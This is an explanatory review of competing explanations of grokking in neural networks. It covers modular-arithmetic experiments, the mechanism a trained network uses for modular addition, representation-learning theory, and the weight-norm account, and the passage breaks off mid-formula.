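# Competing explanations of grokking: why neural networks sometimes generalise long after fitting their training data

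## What has to be explained

Grokking is a delayed improvement in a neural network's performance on examples outside its training data. The network first fits the training data almost perfectly while getting unseen examples wrong. Little seems to change for a long time as training continues, and then accuracy on the unseen examples climbs, often to 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues reported and named the effect in *Grokking* (2022). Practitioners usually expect the opposite, that a network that has fitted its training set will change little afterwards or get somewhat worse on new data. Several groups have since offered explanations. Most tested them on small networks doing modular arithmetic, so the details of that setting matter for judging any of the explanations.

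### The experiment of Power and colleagues

Power and colleagues trained networks to fill in tables. One table was for addition modulo 97, which adds two numbers between 0 and 96 and keeps the remainder after division by 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. The full table has 97 × 97 cells. They trained the network on a random share of the cells and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so nothing in the input showed that 5 lies next to 6. The network could learn about a number only from the equations in which it occurred. Power and colleagues did the same for subtraction, division, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects (the group S5, whose table has 120 × 120 cells).

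The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each symbol into a vector, called its embedding, and combines the vectors at different positions through a mechanism called attention. It then passes the result through further layers and produces a score for every possible answer. This network had two layers and about 400,000 adjustable numbers, or weights, not counting the embeddings.

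In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, with half of the table in the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The loss on held-out equations (a measure of error, defined below) rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall. The delay between fitting the training set and generalising, measured in steps, was about a thousand times as long as the fitting itself.

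This network could have fit the data without finding the rule of division. To check this, the experimenters gave up to 3,000 training equations wrong answers, taken at random from other equations. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, at about the same point in training. For one of the polynomials, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training set and never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table to learn from. At least two kinds of weight settings therefore fit the training equations: memorising solutions, which fail on the held-out cells, and generalising solutions, which succeed there. Both belong to the zero-loss set, which is all the weight settings that fit the training data (almost) perfectly, and grokking is a move from the memorising part of that set to the generalising part.

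### Why training goes on after a perfect score

The scores that the network assigns to the possible answers are called logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Cross-entropy, the loss that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the training set. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, rearrange it in a way that makes its effect plain. For each wrong answer, write g for the gap by which the right answer's logit exceeds that wrong answer's logit. The loss on one example is then

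log(1 + the sum of e^(−g) over all wrong answers).

An answer counts as correct once every gap is positive, but the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen and never reaches zero. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens each positive gap, so each term in the sum shrinks. If three possible answers have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first is right, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits reduces it to 0.14, and multiplying the original logits by ten reduces it to about 0.00005. Accuracy is perfect throughout. The gradient of cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing the weights, usually towards larger values, even when the network makes no mistakes, though the gradient shrinks as the loss falls.

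Weight decay opposes the push towards larger logits by pulling every weight towards zero at each training step. In Varma and colleagues' notation, it adds to the loss a multiple of the squared weight norm (the sum of all squared weights). Large logits ordinarily need large weights, so with weight decay on, training can settle only where the two forces balance.

The optimiser is the rule that converts the gradient (the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest) into a change of the weights. Most grokking experiments use Adam. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. This division removes most of the effect of the gradient's size, so a weight with tiny but steady gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. That matters when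 the loss, and with it the gradient, is nearly zero. AdamW adds weight decay to Adam as a separate step that shrinks each weight directly, without the division. At the settings common in this literature (learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1), each weight shrinks by 0.1% per step, which would cut a weight with no other updates by almost two thirds in 1,000 steps.

An experimenter must also choose how much of the training set to use at each step. Minibatch training uses a random sample, which adds noise to the gradient and therefore to the path of the weights. Full-batch training uses the whole training set and has no such noise. Power and colleagues mostly used minibatches of at most 512 equations.

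### What a generalising solution looks like

The generalising solution for modular addition can be written down. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 until it grokked, then worked out from its weights how it computed its answers. The network adds numbers as rotations around a circle, like hours on a clock face.

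On a clock face with 7 hours, each number a sits at the angle 2πa/7. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn changes nothing, just as adding 7 doesn't change the remainder modulo 7. To add 3 and 6, each candidate answer c gets the logit cos(2π(3 + 6 − c)/7). The right answer, 2, has the largest logit, because its angle is exactly one full turn and the cosine is 1. The logit is 0.62 for 1 and 3, −0.22 for 0 and 4, and −0.90 for 5 and 6.

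The network receives a and b separately, so it has to build this cosine in stages. Its embeddings hold cos(wa) and sin(wa) for each number a, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, fixes how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The attention and the layer after it multiply these values together, which yields the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

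and a matching identity gives the sine. The output weights apply the same kind of identity once more to bring in each candidate c, and the result is cos(w(a + b − c)).

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single cosine is only slightly higher at the right answer than at the next-best one. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed added up cosines of five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five equal 1 at the right answer, but some of them are usually low at a wrong answer. The following values are for wrong answers that miss by 8 and by 16, assuming equal weight on each frequency, which is only roughly true of the real network.

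| Frequency k | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone would barely separate the three candidates. The sum over frequencies separates them by a wide margin, and larger weights widen that margin, which lowers the cross-entropy loss.

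There is good evidence that the network works this way. A sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variance in its logits. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies. These results come from small transformers on one task, so they do not show that generalising solutions are equally tidy elsewhere.

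These few waves give the right answer in all 12,769 cells of the table, including those absent from the training set, so they would not have to change if more training data were added. A memorising solution has to treat each training equation as a separate fact. Nobody has described how that solution works with similar precision. Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the memorising algorithm, and they measure it as whatever remains of the logits after subtracting the cosines.

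### The facts

The delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks. On the permutation table, Power and colleagues found that when they trained on around 25 to 30% of the data, removing a single percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, a cut from 30% to 25% makes the time roughly five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, and if anything it fell. Final accuracy stayed at 100% over this range, so the amount of data affected only when the network generalised. Nanda and colleagues, working modulo 113, saw immediate generalisation with 60% of the table or more, grokking with 30 to 50%, and no generalisation within 40,000 steps with 10 or 20%. They also trained a network on five-digit addition. Training and test loss fell together when the network constantly received new sums, but the same kind of network grokked when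 it was trained on only 700.

Weight decay shortens the delay. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks grokked later with less of it, and that with the smaller modulus 53 they generalised at weight decay 5 but never at 1. In Power and colleagues' comparison of training methods on the permutation table, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise within 100,000 steps, relative to most alternatives. A version that pulled the weights towards their starting values instead of zero also helped, though less, which is hard to reconcile with the view that small weights alone explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues also tried a different penalty on large weights, proportional to their absolute size, and never got grokking from it, but they did get it from moderate rates of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

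Grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues used plain Adam for their million-step run on division, to show how late generalisation can begin. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking in their one-layer networks unless they added some form of regularisation (weight decay, dropout or another restraint on the solution). The two experiments differed in network depth and batch size, and the standard run of Nanda and colleagues lasted only 40,000 steps, so the results do not contradict each other. They do suggest that grokking is slower and more fragile without weight decay. An explanation based on weight decay alone is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues concede about their own.

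Grokking does not need minibatch noise either. Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues both saw clear grokking when training with full batches and weight decay. Power and colleagues got some generalisation from full-batch Adam without weight decay or added noise, but only when a large share of the table was in the training set. With that much training data, training and test accuracy tend to rise close together, so this result is weak evidence about long delays.

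Grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tables. *Omnigrok* (2022), by Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, reports it for images of handwritten digits, film reviews and properties of molecules, although the effect is weaker and required a somewhat non-standard training setup. Some linear models grok too. Varma and colleagues later reported two related phenomena that serve as tests of the hypotheses, semi-grokking (delayed generalisation that stops part way) and ungrokking (a return to poor generalisation after further training on a smaller dataset).

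### Three questions

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) splits the question of why grokking happens into three: how networks generalise on these tasks at all, why the time to generalise rises sharply near a critical training-set size, and under what conditions generalisation comes late. A slightly different division makes the hypotheses easier to compare.

An explanation of grokking has to answer three questions. The first, preference, is what favours the generalising solution over the memorising one. Both fit the training data, so the preference must come from some feature of training other than training accuracy. The second, delay, is why the network reaches the favoured solution so late, when it reached the memorising one in under 1,000 steps. The third, drive, is what keeps moving the weights once the training loss is near zero and its gradient has almost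 disappeared.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Weight decay is an obvious candidate for the drive, since it does not weaken as the loss shrinks. But it would move the network away from the generalising solution if that solution needed larger weights than the memorising one, and it would produce no delay if the network learned both equally fast. Grokking occurs under full-batch training, so the drive need not be sampling noise, but this does not explain why training favours the generalising solution.

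Five hypotheses have dominated the discussion.

- Liu and colleagues hold that a network generalises when its embeddings take on the structure of the task, as with the clock face, and that it does so late when the layers reading the embeddings overfit before that structure has formed.
- *Omnigrok* puts the delay down to large initial weights, with which a network fits the training set quickly but generalises only after its weight norm has slowly come down; a related account speaks of a late change from fixed to learned features.
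- Vimal Thilak and colleagues (2022) point to slingshots, recurrent spikes in the training loss that occur with optimisers such as Adam and throw the weights into new regions.
- Beren Millidge (2022) suggested that the weights wander at random through the zero-loss set until they come upon a solution that generalises.
- Varma and colleagues, developing an idea that Nanda and colleagues had sketched, describe a competition in which weight decay favours the generalising mechanism because it produces larger logits for the same weight norm, while the memorising mechanism gets a head start because the network learns it faster.

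Researchers are still proposing new explanations. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of measurements used in grokking research, cites one paper that attributes grokking to noise-driven escape from metastable phases and another that derives a law for the delay before generalisation from a separation of norms.

The five explanations are only partly rivals, although Varma and colleagues present them as competing answers to a single question. The random walk and the slingshots mainly explain the drive, while large initial weights mainly explain the delay. The representation hypothesis is strongest in explaining what makes a solution generalise and how much data that takes. Only the competition between mechanisms is meant to explain preference and delay together. More than one explanation could be true of the same training run.

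## The difficulty of learning a good representation

Liu and colleagues' hypothesis depends on how the embeddings are arranged. In the right arrangement, each answer the network has learned also determines the answers to other equations. Using a model simple enough to solve analytically, they calculated how fast that arrangement should form and how much data it requires.

### A toy model of addition

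The model learns ordinary addition, without remainders, of the numbers 0 to p − 1. Each number a has a trainable embedding E_a. The model adds the two embeddings of a pair and passes the result to a decoder, a small trainable network that produces the answer:

(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b).

The order of the two numbers makes no difference here, so a + b and b + a count as one example. For p = 10 the full table has 55 pairs.

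The decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings, so it must give the same answer to any two pairs with the same sum vector. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. A network that has fitted its training set returns 14 for the vector E_6 + E_8. If E_5 + E_9 is the same vector, the network also returns 14 for 5 + 9. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, with 5 and 9 at one pair of opposite corners and 6 and 8 at the other.

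To measure how good a set of embeddings is, Liu and colleagues list every possible parallelogram that agrees with arithmetic (every case of i + j = m + n) and compute the share for which E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n holds within a small tolerance. They call this share the representation quality index. It is 1 when the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line and close to 0 when they are random. The parallelograms can also be used to predict accuracy. The network should answer a pair correctly if the pair is in the training set or if a parallelogram joins it to a training pair. For p = 10 and embeddings with a single coordinate, the predicted accuracy agreed well with the accuracy of trained networks.

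### Why training should produce parallelograms

If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the decoder must produce the same output for both. Liu and colleagues assume an ideal decoder, which never gives two different inputs the same output. It can fit both pairs only if E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8. Any two training pairs with the same sum therefore impose an equation on the embeddings, and these equations can be combined to give others.

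With p = 6, seven of the 21 pairs are enough to fix the whole arrangement (Liu and colleagues count eight, but they list 2 + 4 twice). Fitting 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 makes the step from 0 to 1 equal to the step from 3 to 4. Fitting 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 makes the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 4 to 5. The pairs 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 put 1 halfway between 0 and 2, and 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 put 3 halfway between 2 and 4, so all five steps are equal.

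Even a perfect arrangement is not enough to get every answer right, because the decoder also needs at least one training example of each sum. The seven pairs have the sums 2, 4 and 6, so none of them forms a parallelogram with 2 + 3.

To describe how the arrangement forms over time, Liu and colleagues replace the real training loss with a simpler one, which they call the effective loss. For every two training pairs with the same sum, it takes the squared distance between their summed vectors. It averages these distances and divides by the total squared length of the embeddings:

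ℓ_eff = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² / Σ_k |E_k|².

Without the division, the embeddings could reduce the loss by shrinking to zero. The formula does not include the decoder. Liu and colleagues derive it from a linear decoder whose learning rate goes to zero. In that limit, two training pairs with the same answer attract each other with a force proportional to the distance between their summed vectors.

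The effective loss is quadratic in the embeddings, so gradient descent on it is a linear process. Write R for the list of embeddings, taking one coordinate at a time. Apart from an overall rescaling,

dR/dt = −HR,

where H is a p × p matrix that depends on which pairs are in the training set. In the smallest interesting case there are three numbers and one equation, E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1. The process leaves the average position of the three points and the distance from 0 to 2 as they were. Only the error E_0 + E_2 − 2E_1 changes, and it shrinks exponentially until 1 lies midway between its neighbours.

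Larger cases work the same way. The embeddings split into p components (the eigenvectors of H), and each decays as e^(−λt), where the rate λ is its eigenvalue. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching an evenly spaced line leaves it evenly spaced. The third smallest, λ₃, sets the time to generalise because it is the rate for the departure from even spacing that is slowest to shrink. That departure shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(λ₃η) steps, where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. In the example that Liu and colleagues plot, the embeddings took about three times that many steps to form an evenly spaced line.

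### The critical amount of data

If the training pairs impose too few equations, λ₃ is zero. Some departure from the line then doesn't increase the loss, so training doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues calculate that for p = 10, the chance that a random training set forces a linear arrangement rises sharply when the set contains around 40% of the table, or 22 pairs.

A simple count gives much the same figure. Determining ten positions, up to shifting and stretching, takes eight equations. Each group of k training pairs with the same sum provides k − 1 equations. On average, 22 random pairs cover between 13 and 14 of the 19 possible sums, which gives slightly more than eight equations. Seventeen pairs give about five. Some parallelograms still form just below the threshold, so the theory allows partial generalisation there.

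Trained networks behaved roughly as predicted. The number of steps they needed to reach a quality index of 0.95 rose steeply near a training fraction of 40%. Above that fraction, it fell as the training set grew, in line with the shorter delays that Power and colleagues had seen with more data. The predicted and actual step counts agreed only qualitatively. Liu and colleagues also tried the permutations of three objects, with matrices as embeddings and matrix multiplication in place of the sum, and found a threshold near 50%. On this task the networks were often more accurate than their parallelograms could account for, so they must have had some other way of generalising.

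The 40% figure should not be applied to larger tables. With p = 100, the same count requires 98 equations, and 297 pairs, less than 6% of the table, would supply them. Yet in Nanda and colleagues' runs of 40,000 steps, 20% of a table of similar size was not enough. Their task was modular, so the comparison is loose, and under the theory, a small λ₃ and too little training time could explain the failure. The comparison still suggests that in larger tables the data contain enough information well before a network uses it.

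Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, calculated exactly how much a training set reveals about a ten-by-ten modular addition table. Removing whole rows from training leaves their answers undetermined. With no, one, two or three rows missing, the best possible expected accuracy on the 30 test equations was 100%, 71%, 43% and 14% respectively. None of 144 transformers, with between 12,000 and 50 million weights, significantly exceeded the limit for its training set. With one row missing, however, only 7 of 36 runs reached 70%, although the data allowed 71%, so knowing the limit does little to predict whether a network will reach it.

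### Four phases of learning

The effective theory gives a time to generalise but can't explain the delay, because it has no decoder to fit the training set early. To study the delay, Liu and colleagues returned to training real networks and varied how fast the embeddings and the decoder learned. They sorted the outcomes into four phases, using a threshold of 90% accuracy and a limit of 100,000 steps.

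| Phase | Fits the training set in time | Generalises in time | Steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

For addition with p = 10, they trained on 45 of the 55 pairs, twice the critical amount, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failures. They varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder from 0.00001 to 0.01. Networks with a fast decoder and slow embeddings memorised, because the decoder learned to tell the training pairs apart before the embeddings had moved into place. Networks with fast embeddings and a very slow decoder generalised, but late, because the decoder took so long to train. Comprehension required embeddings that learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

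Liu and colleagues varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and found grokking in a range of settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation. They conclude that grokking results from badly chosen training settings. Starting the embeddings closer together also led to comprehension, which connects this hypothesis to the one about large initial weights.

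Part of the pattern also appeared in a transformer learning addition modulo 53. Strong dropout in its decoder cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps and removed the grokking. Weight decay on the decoder also helped a good deal, though it had not helped in the toy model. Liu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the transformer's much larger embeddings, which have 256 coordinates, but did not test this.

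### What the toy model assumes

The toy model is built to add the embeddings of its two inputs. Liu and colleagues defend this with a theorem, which states that any function of two inputs whose order doesn't matter can be written as Dec(E_a + E_b), given suitable embeddings and a suitable decoder. But the theorem only shows that this form exists. A transformer has to learn how to combine its two inputs, and that may take as long as arranging the embeddings.

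Exact parallelograms also fit modular addition badly. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6. If each hour is an arrow of length 1 from the centre, the arrows for 1 and 5 add up to an arrow of length 1 pointing at 3. The arrows for 2 and 4 add up to an arrow of length 1.73, also pointing at 3. A decoder that uses only direction treats the two sums as equal, even though the four points do not form a parallelogram. With an odd number of hours, the clock face contains no exact parallelograms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring distance by what the decoder can distinguish. They also note that, in many dimensions, a network can generalise well with an index near zero if its decoder ignores the disordered dimensions.

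The assumption of an ideal decoder is a more serious difficulty. A memorising network gives the same answer to two unrelated vectors, which an ideal decoder cannot do. In small tests with p = 4, trained networks often formed fewer parallelograms than the training data implied, and fast decoders did worse than slow ones. The assumption also obscures what drives the embeddings to rearrange. In the linear derivation, the attraction between two pairs disappears as soon as the decoder gives both the same output. Once a flexible decoder has fitted the training set, the rearrangement must therefore be driven by something outside the theory, such as weight decay or the small remaining gradient of cross-entropy.

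In the transformer, the embeddings showed no visible structure while the network was memorising, and they formed a circle when it generalised. The hypothesis predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if some other process caused both the circle and the generalisation. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires finer measurements during the delay, or experiments that change the representation directly.

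### Measuring the representation apart from the read-out

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) define the encoder as everything before the last layer, and the read-out as the last layer, which turns the encoder's vectors into logits. Their "representation" therefore includes much of what Liu and colleagues would call the decoder. They trained transformers and simpler feed-forward networks on addition modulo 113, on permutations of five objects, and on a parity task in which three of 40 inputs determine the answer.

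Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which its vectors can be randomly projected with an even chance that flat boundaries will still separate the answers. A lower number means the encoder has separated the answers more robustly. In every combination of task and network, part of the fall in this number came before test accuracy began to rise. That part was roughly 20 to 80% of the fall measured on training examples and 5 to 50% of the fall measured on test examples. During the same period, the encoder's vectors matched the correct labels much better on training examples than on test examples, so updates to the read-out mainly helped on the training set. This mismatch faded as the networks generalised, and it was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

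These results support the view that the representation improves slowly after the read-out has already fitted the training data. They are evidence against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay fixed until the jump. The evidence is weaker at the lower end of the test range, where a network makes only 5% of its progress before the jump, which is close to what we would expect from a sudden change. The measurements are also observational, and the averages come from only three random seeds.

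Liu and colleagues had made a network grok handwritten digits by using large initial weights and only 1,000 training images. Measured with the same tools, the representation in this case instead got worse during the delay. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, both the deterioration and the grokking disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore call this case spurious, though one could equally say that delayed generalisation can have more than one cause.

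### Changing the representation

The most direct test is to give a network good embeddings and see whether the delay remains. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a feed-forward network on 25% of the table for addition modulo 113 and varied only how the numbers were represented. The network grokked when each number was a separate, unrelated symbol, and also when each was a vector from one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which carries general information about numbers. With binary digits, it improved gradually. When each number was a set of cosines and sines, like the positions on Nanda and colleagues' clock faces, the network fitted the training set and generalised at the same time. For multiplication, the sharp late jump occurred even with binary digits, so the embedding has to suit the task.

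Xu and colleagues then looked for good embeddings without knowing the solution in advance. They trained a small network until it began to generalise, then used its embeddings to initialise those of a larger one. In a two-layer transformer initialised this way, the gap between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy was 46 epochs (passes through the training data). With GrokFast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient, the gap was 1,119 epochs. For an eight-layer transformer, the whole procedure, including training the small network, took about a fifth as long as training from scratch.

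The transfer also restricts the larger network's embeddings to a few dimensions, which might have helped by itself. To see how much the content of the embeddings mattered, Xu and colleagues took them from the small network at eight points in its training. The larger network approached perfect generalisation with little delay only when the small one had already grokked. This is good evidence that the content matters, but it also means that part of the delay now occurs in the small network, which takes less compute to train.

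Ootani's experiments make the representation harder to learn instead. In each task the digits stand for numbers, but the first and second positions can use different codes, so the same digit can mean a different number in each. The more the codes disagree, the less a single embedding can serve both positions. With identical codes, every run generalised. When it took four swaps to turn one code into the other, 7 of 12 runs generalised within 15,000 epochs in networks with 12,000 weights, 2 of 12 with 1 million and none with 50 million. Lower learning rates and a tripled training budget barely helped the largest network. The optimiser was the same in all the main comparisons, so it cannot account for the difference, but the conflict between codes may make learning harder for the later layers as much as for the embeddings.

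A network's architecture can also favour one representation over another. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, fixed a transformer's attention to weight all positions equally, which comes close to building in the sum E_a + E_b. On addition modulo 113, with 30% of the table for training, the delay disappeared. This supports the suspicion that the toy model assumes away part of the difficulty. A second change, which fixed the length of the network's internal vectors and limited the size of its logits, removed the delay in modular addition and multiplication. On permutations of five objects, however, the network reached perfect training accuracy but never generalised in the time allowed. Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only where it suits the structure of the task. Because the constraint also limits logits and vector lengths, its success on addition does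 not show whether the delay comes from the difficulty of learning a good representation or from large norms.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tried to make that separation. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with a second loss, which pulled together the internal vectors of examples in the same group and pushed those of different groups apart. Only the grouping changed between conditions. Howe grouped the examples by the true answer, a + b; by the difference, a − b, which needs the same cosines and sines in a different combination; or at random. A further control had no second loss but matched, at each step, the weight norms of the runs grouped by the true answer.

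| Condition | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs | Median epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
| True groups, weak | 8 of 10 | 28,725 |
| True groups, medium | 6 of 10 | 33,325 |
| True groups, strong | 8 of 10 | 24,400 |
| Groups by difference | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | Over 50,000 |
| Copied weight norms | 0 of 15 | Over 50,000 |

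Random groups prevented generalisation, so pressure towards the wrong representation can block it. The copied norms show that the successful runs did not succeed because of their norms, which were two to three times the usual size. But the table does not prove Howe's stronger claim that the delay is the time a network needs to form the right structure. If that were the whole explanation, supplying the structure through the true groups should have helped more consistently. Ordinary training succeeded every time, and the true groups made it less reliable. They produced the fastest single run, 2.75 times as fast as ordinary training from the same starting weights, but in the median comparison they sped up training only at the strongest setting.

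Howe attributes the failures to the growth in weight norm that the second loss causes. Holding the norm at 45 while keeping the true groups made all ten runs generalise, at a median of 8.6 times the usual speed. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), a companion paper by Howe, shows that training with a fixed norm could be just as fast without the second loss, but only at one exact value of the norm. It failed away from that value, whereas training with the second loss stayed fast across the whole range tested. The paper also shows that the network needs very little information about the task. Grouping only a + b with b + a, without using the answers, made all 15 runs generalise, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. Nearly all of the benefit came from a short period early in training.

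## Large initial weights and the slow fall of the weight norm

Liu and colleagues had found that starting the embeddings closer together could remove the delay. In *Omnigrok*, three of them (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark) turned to the size of all the weights, and proposed that solutions which generalise have weight norms close to a particular value, w_c. A network that starts well above w_c fits the training set near its starting point and generalises only once weight decay has reduced its norm.

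### Training and test loss at a fixed norm

To isolate the effect of the weight norm, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark hold it constant during training. After every optimiser step, they multiply all the weights by a common factor to restore the chosen norm, so training can change only the direction of the weight vector. They record the training and test losses at convergence, then repeat the procedure at other norms.

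The training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm. It is high at small norms, where the network cannot fit the data, and stays near zero at every norm above w_c, because a network can always add norm in weights that don't affect its output. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near w_c. It is higher below w_c, where the network fits neither the training data nor the test data, and above w_c, where many solutions fit the training data and training tends to find one that generalises badly.

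*Omnigrok* describes the U-shaped curve of test loss against weight norm as common in experiments, but does not prove that it must occur. The curve also covers only the solutions that training finds. If useless weights can raise the norm of a memorising network, they can do the same for a generalising one, so solutions that generalise also exist at large norms.

On this account, grokking happens at weight norms above w_c, where the training loss is flat but the test loss is not. Weight decay lowers the norm towards w_c, and the distance it has to fall from its starting value produces the delay. The account identifies where the good solutions found by training lie, but the two curves do not explain why they lie there.

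### How long the fall takes

Suppose the training loss is so small that its gradient no longer matters. With learning rate η and weight decay γ, AdamW then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ at each step. From a starting norm w₀, the norm after t steps is

w(t) = w₀(1 − ηγ)^t ≈ w₀e^(−ηγt).

Setting this equal to w_c gives the time to generalise:

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ).

*Omnigrok* first gives the formula for the delay as ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, measured in units of 1/η steps, and includes the learning rate η in a later equation. Halving the weight decay γ doubles the delay, but doubling the initial norm w₀ adds only a fixed number of steps, however large w₀ already was.

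The paper's simplest test uses two small networks of the same design. A "teacher" with random weights labels the data, and a "student" learns from 100 of these examples for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. An answer counts as correct if its error is below 0.01. The student's test loss was lowest when its norm was about that of a standard random start, so a student that begins at twice the standard scale has to halve its norm. Since ln 2 is 0.693, the formula gives

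- 0.693 / (0.0003 × 0.03), or about 77,000 steps, at weight decay 0.03;
- 0.693 / (0.0003 × 1), or about 2,300 steps, at weight decay 1.

The students behaved as the formula implies. Those that started at twice the standard scale never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a decay of 0.03, and generalised much sooner with a decay of 1. From 0.03 to 1, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not change. Students that started at half the standard scale generalised quickly with any decay or none. However, the teacher's weights also had the standard scale, so the experiment's design may have determined the value of w_c.

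The step counts depend on how the decay enters the update. *Omnigrok* names Adam as the optimiser in this test and writes the decay as a penalty added to the loss. If Adam had divided the penalty's gradient by the size of recent gradients, the penalty's strength would have mattered little once the gradient of the loss itself had vanished. The inverse proportion suggests that the decay was a separate step, as in AdamW, and the calculation above assumes so. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, that a penalty of γ times the squared norm has the gradient 2γw, so under plain gradient descent it shrinks the weights twice as fast as a separate decay step with the same γ.

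### Inducing grokking in other tasks

The two curves also suggest how to produce grokking on an ordinary task. With a small training set, the training loss stays flat at large weight norms while the test loss rises, and large initial weights start the network in that region. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used this method to produce grokking on handwritten digits (MNIST), film reviews (IMDb) and a property of small molecules (QM9).

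| Task | Training examples | Starting scale (standard = 1) | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,000 | 9 | 0.1 to 1 | Late generalisation, with a time inversely proportional to decay |
| Film reviews | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | Fit within 100 steps, test improvement from about step 1,000 |
| Molecules | 200 | 3 | 0 | Sharp fall in test loss near step 10,000 |

None of the three tasks grokked from standard starting weights. More data also made grokking less likely. For the digits, it widened the range of norms with low test error. For the reviews and molecules, it gave the training and test curves a similar shape, which left no region where a network could fit the training data and still have high test error.

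These experiments establish that large starting weights can produce a delay, but their support for the formula is uneven. In the film review comparison, the networks differed in weight decay as well as starting weights, because the one with standard weights had no decay. The network for molecules had no decay either, so the formula predicts an infinite delay, but its test loss fell. *Omnigrok* infers that some implicit regularisation caused this but does not identify it. With very weak decay, the digit networks also generalised sooner than the formula predicts. They may grok for a different reason from networks trained on arithmetic, since Chou and colleagues found that the representation of the digits gets worse during the delay.

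### Why arithmetic groks from ordinary starting weights

Networks grok modular arithmetic even when their initial weights are not enlarged. *Omnigrok* explains this by arguing that the right weight norm, w_c, depends on the representation. The decoder has to learn on the order of p² separate cases if the embeddings of p numbers are random, but only on the order of p if they are evenly spaced. Learning more cases requires larger weights, so w_c is higher for random embeddings, and a norm that suits them is too large for evenly spaced ones.

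Liu, Michaud and Tegmark work this out with the toy model of addition from the previous section. They mix random and evenly spaced embeddings in varying proportions,

R = mR_random + (1 − m)R_linear,

and call m the messiness of the representation. They then compute the training and test loss for each combination of messiness and decoder norm. At large norms the training loss is near zero whatever the messiness, so almost no gradient is left to tidy the embeddings. The test loss there depends heavily on messiness.

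A network that groks crosses this map in stages. It first fits the training set with messy embeddings and a large norm. The logarithm of the norm then falls at the constant speed ηγ, with the messiness almost unchanged. Eventually the norm becomes too small for the decoder to fit messy embeddings, and the training loss begins to rise. Its gradient now pushes towards a larger norm and tidier embeddings. Weight decay cancels the push on the norm, so the network slides along the edge of the flat region, becoming tidier until it generalises. If L is the total distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h the messiness to remove, and θ the angle between the edge and the norm axis, the time is

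t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηγ),

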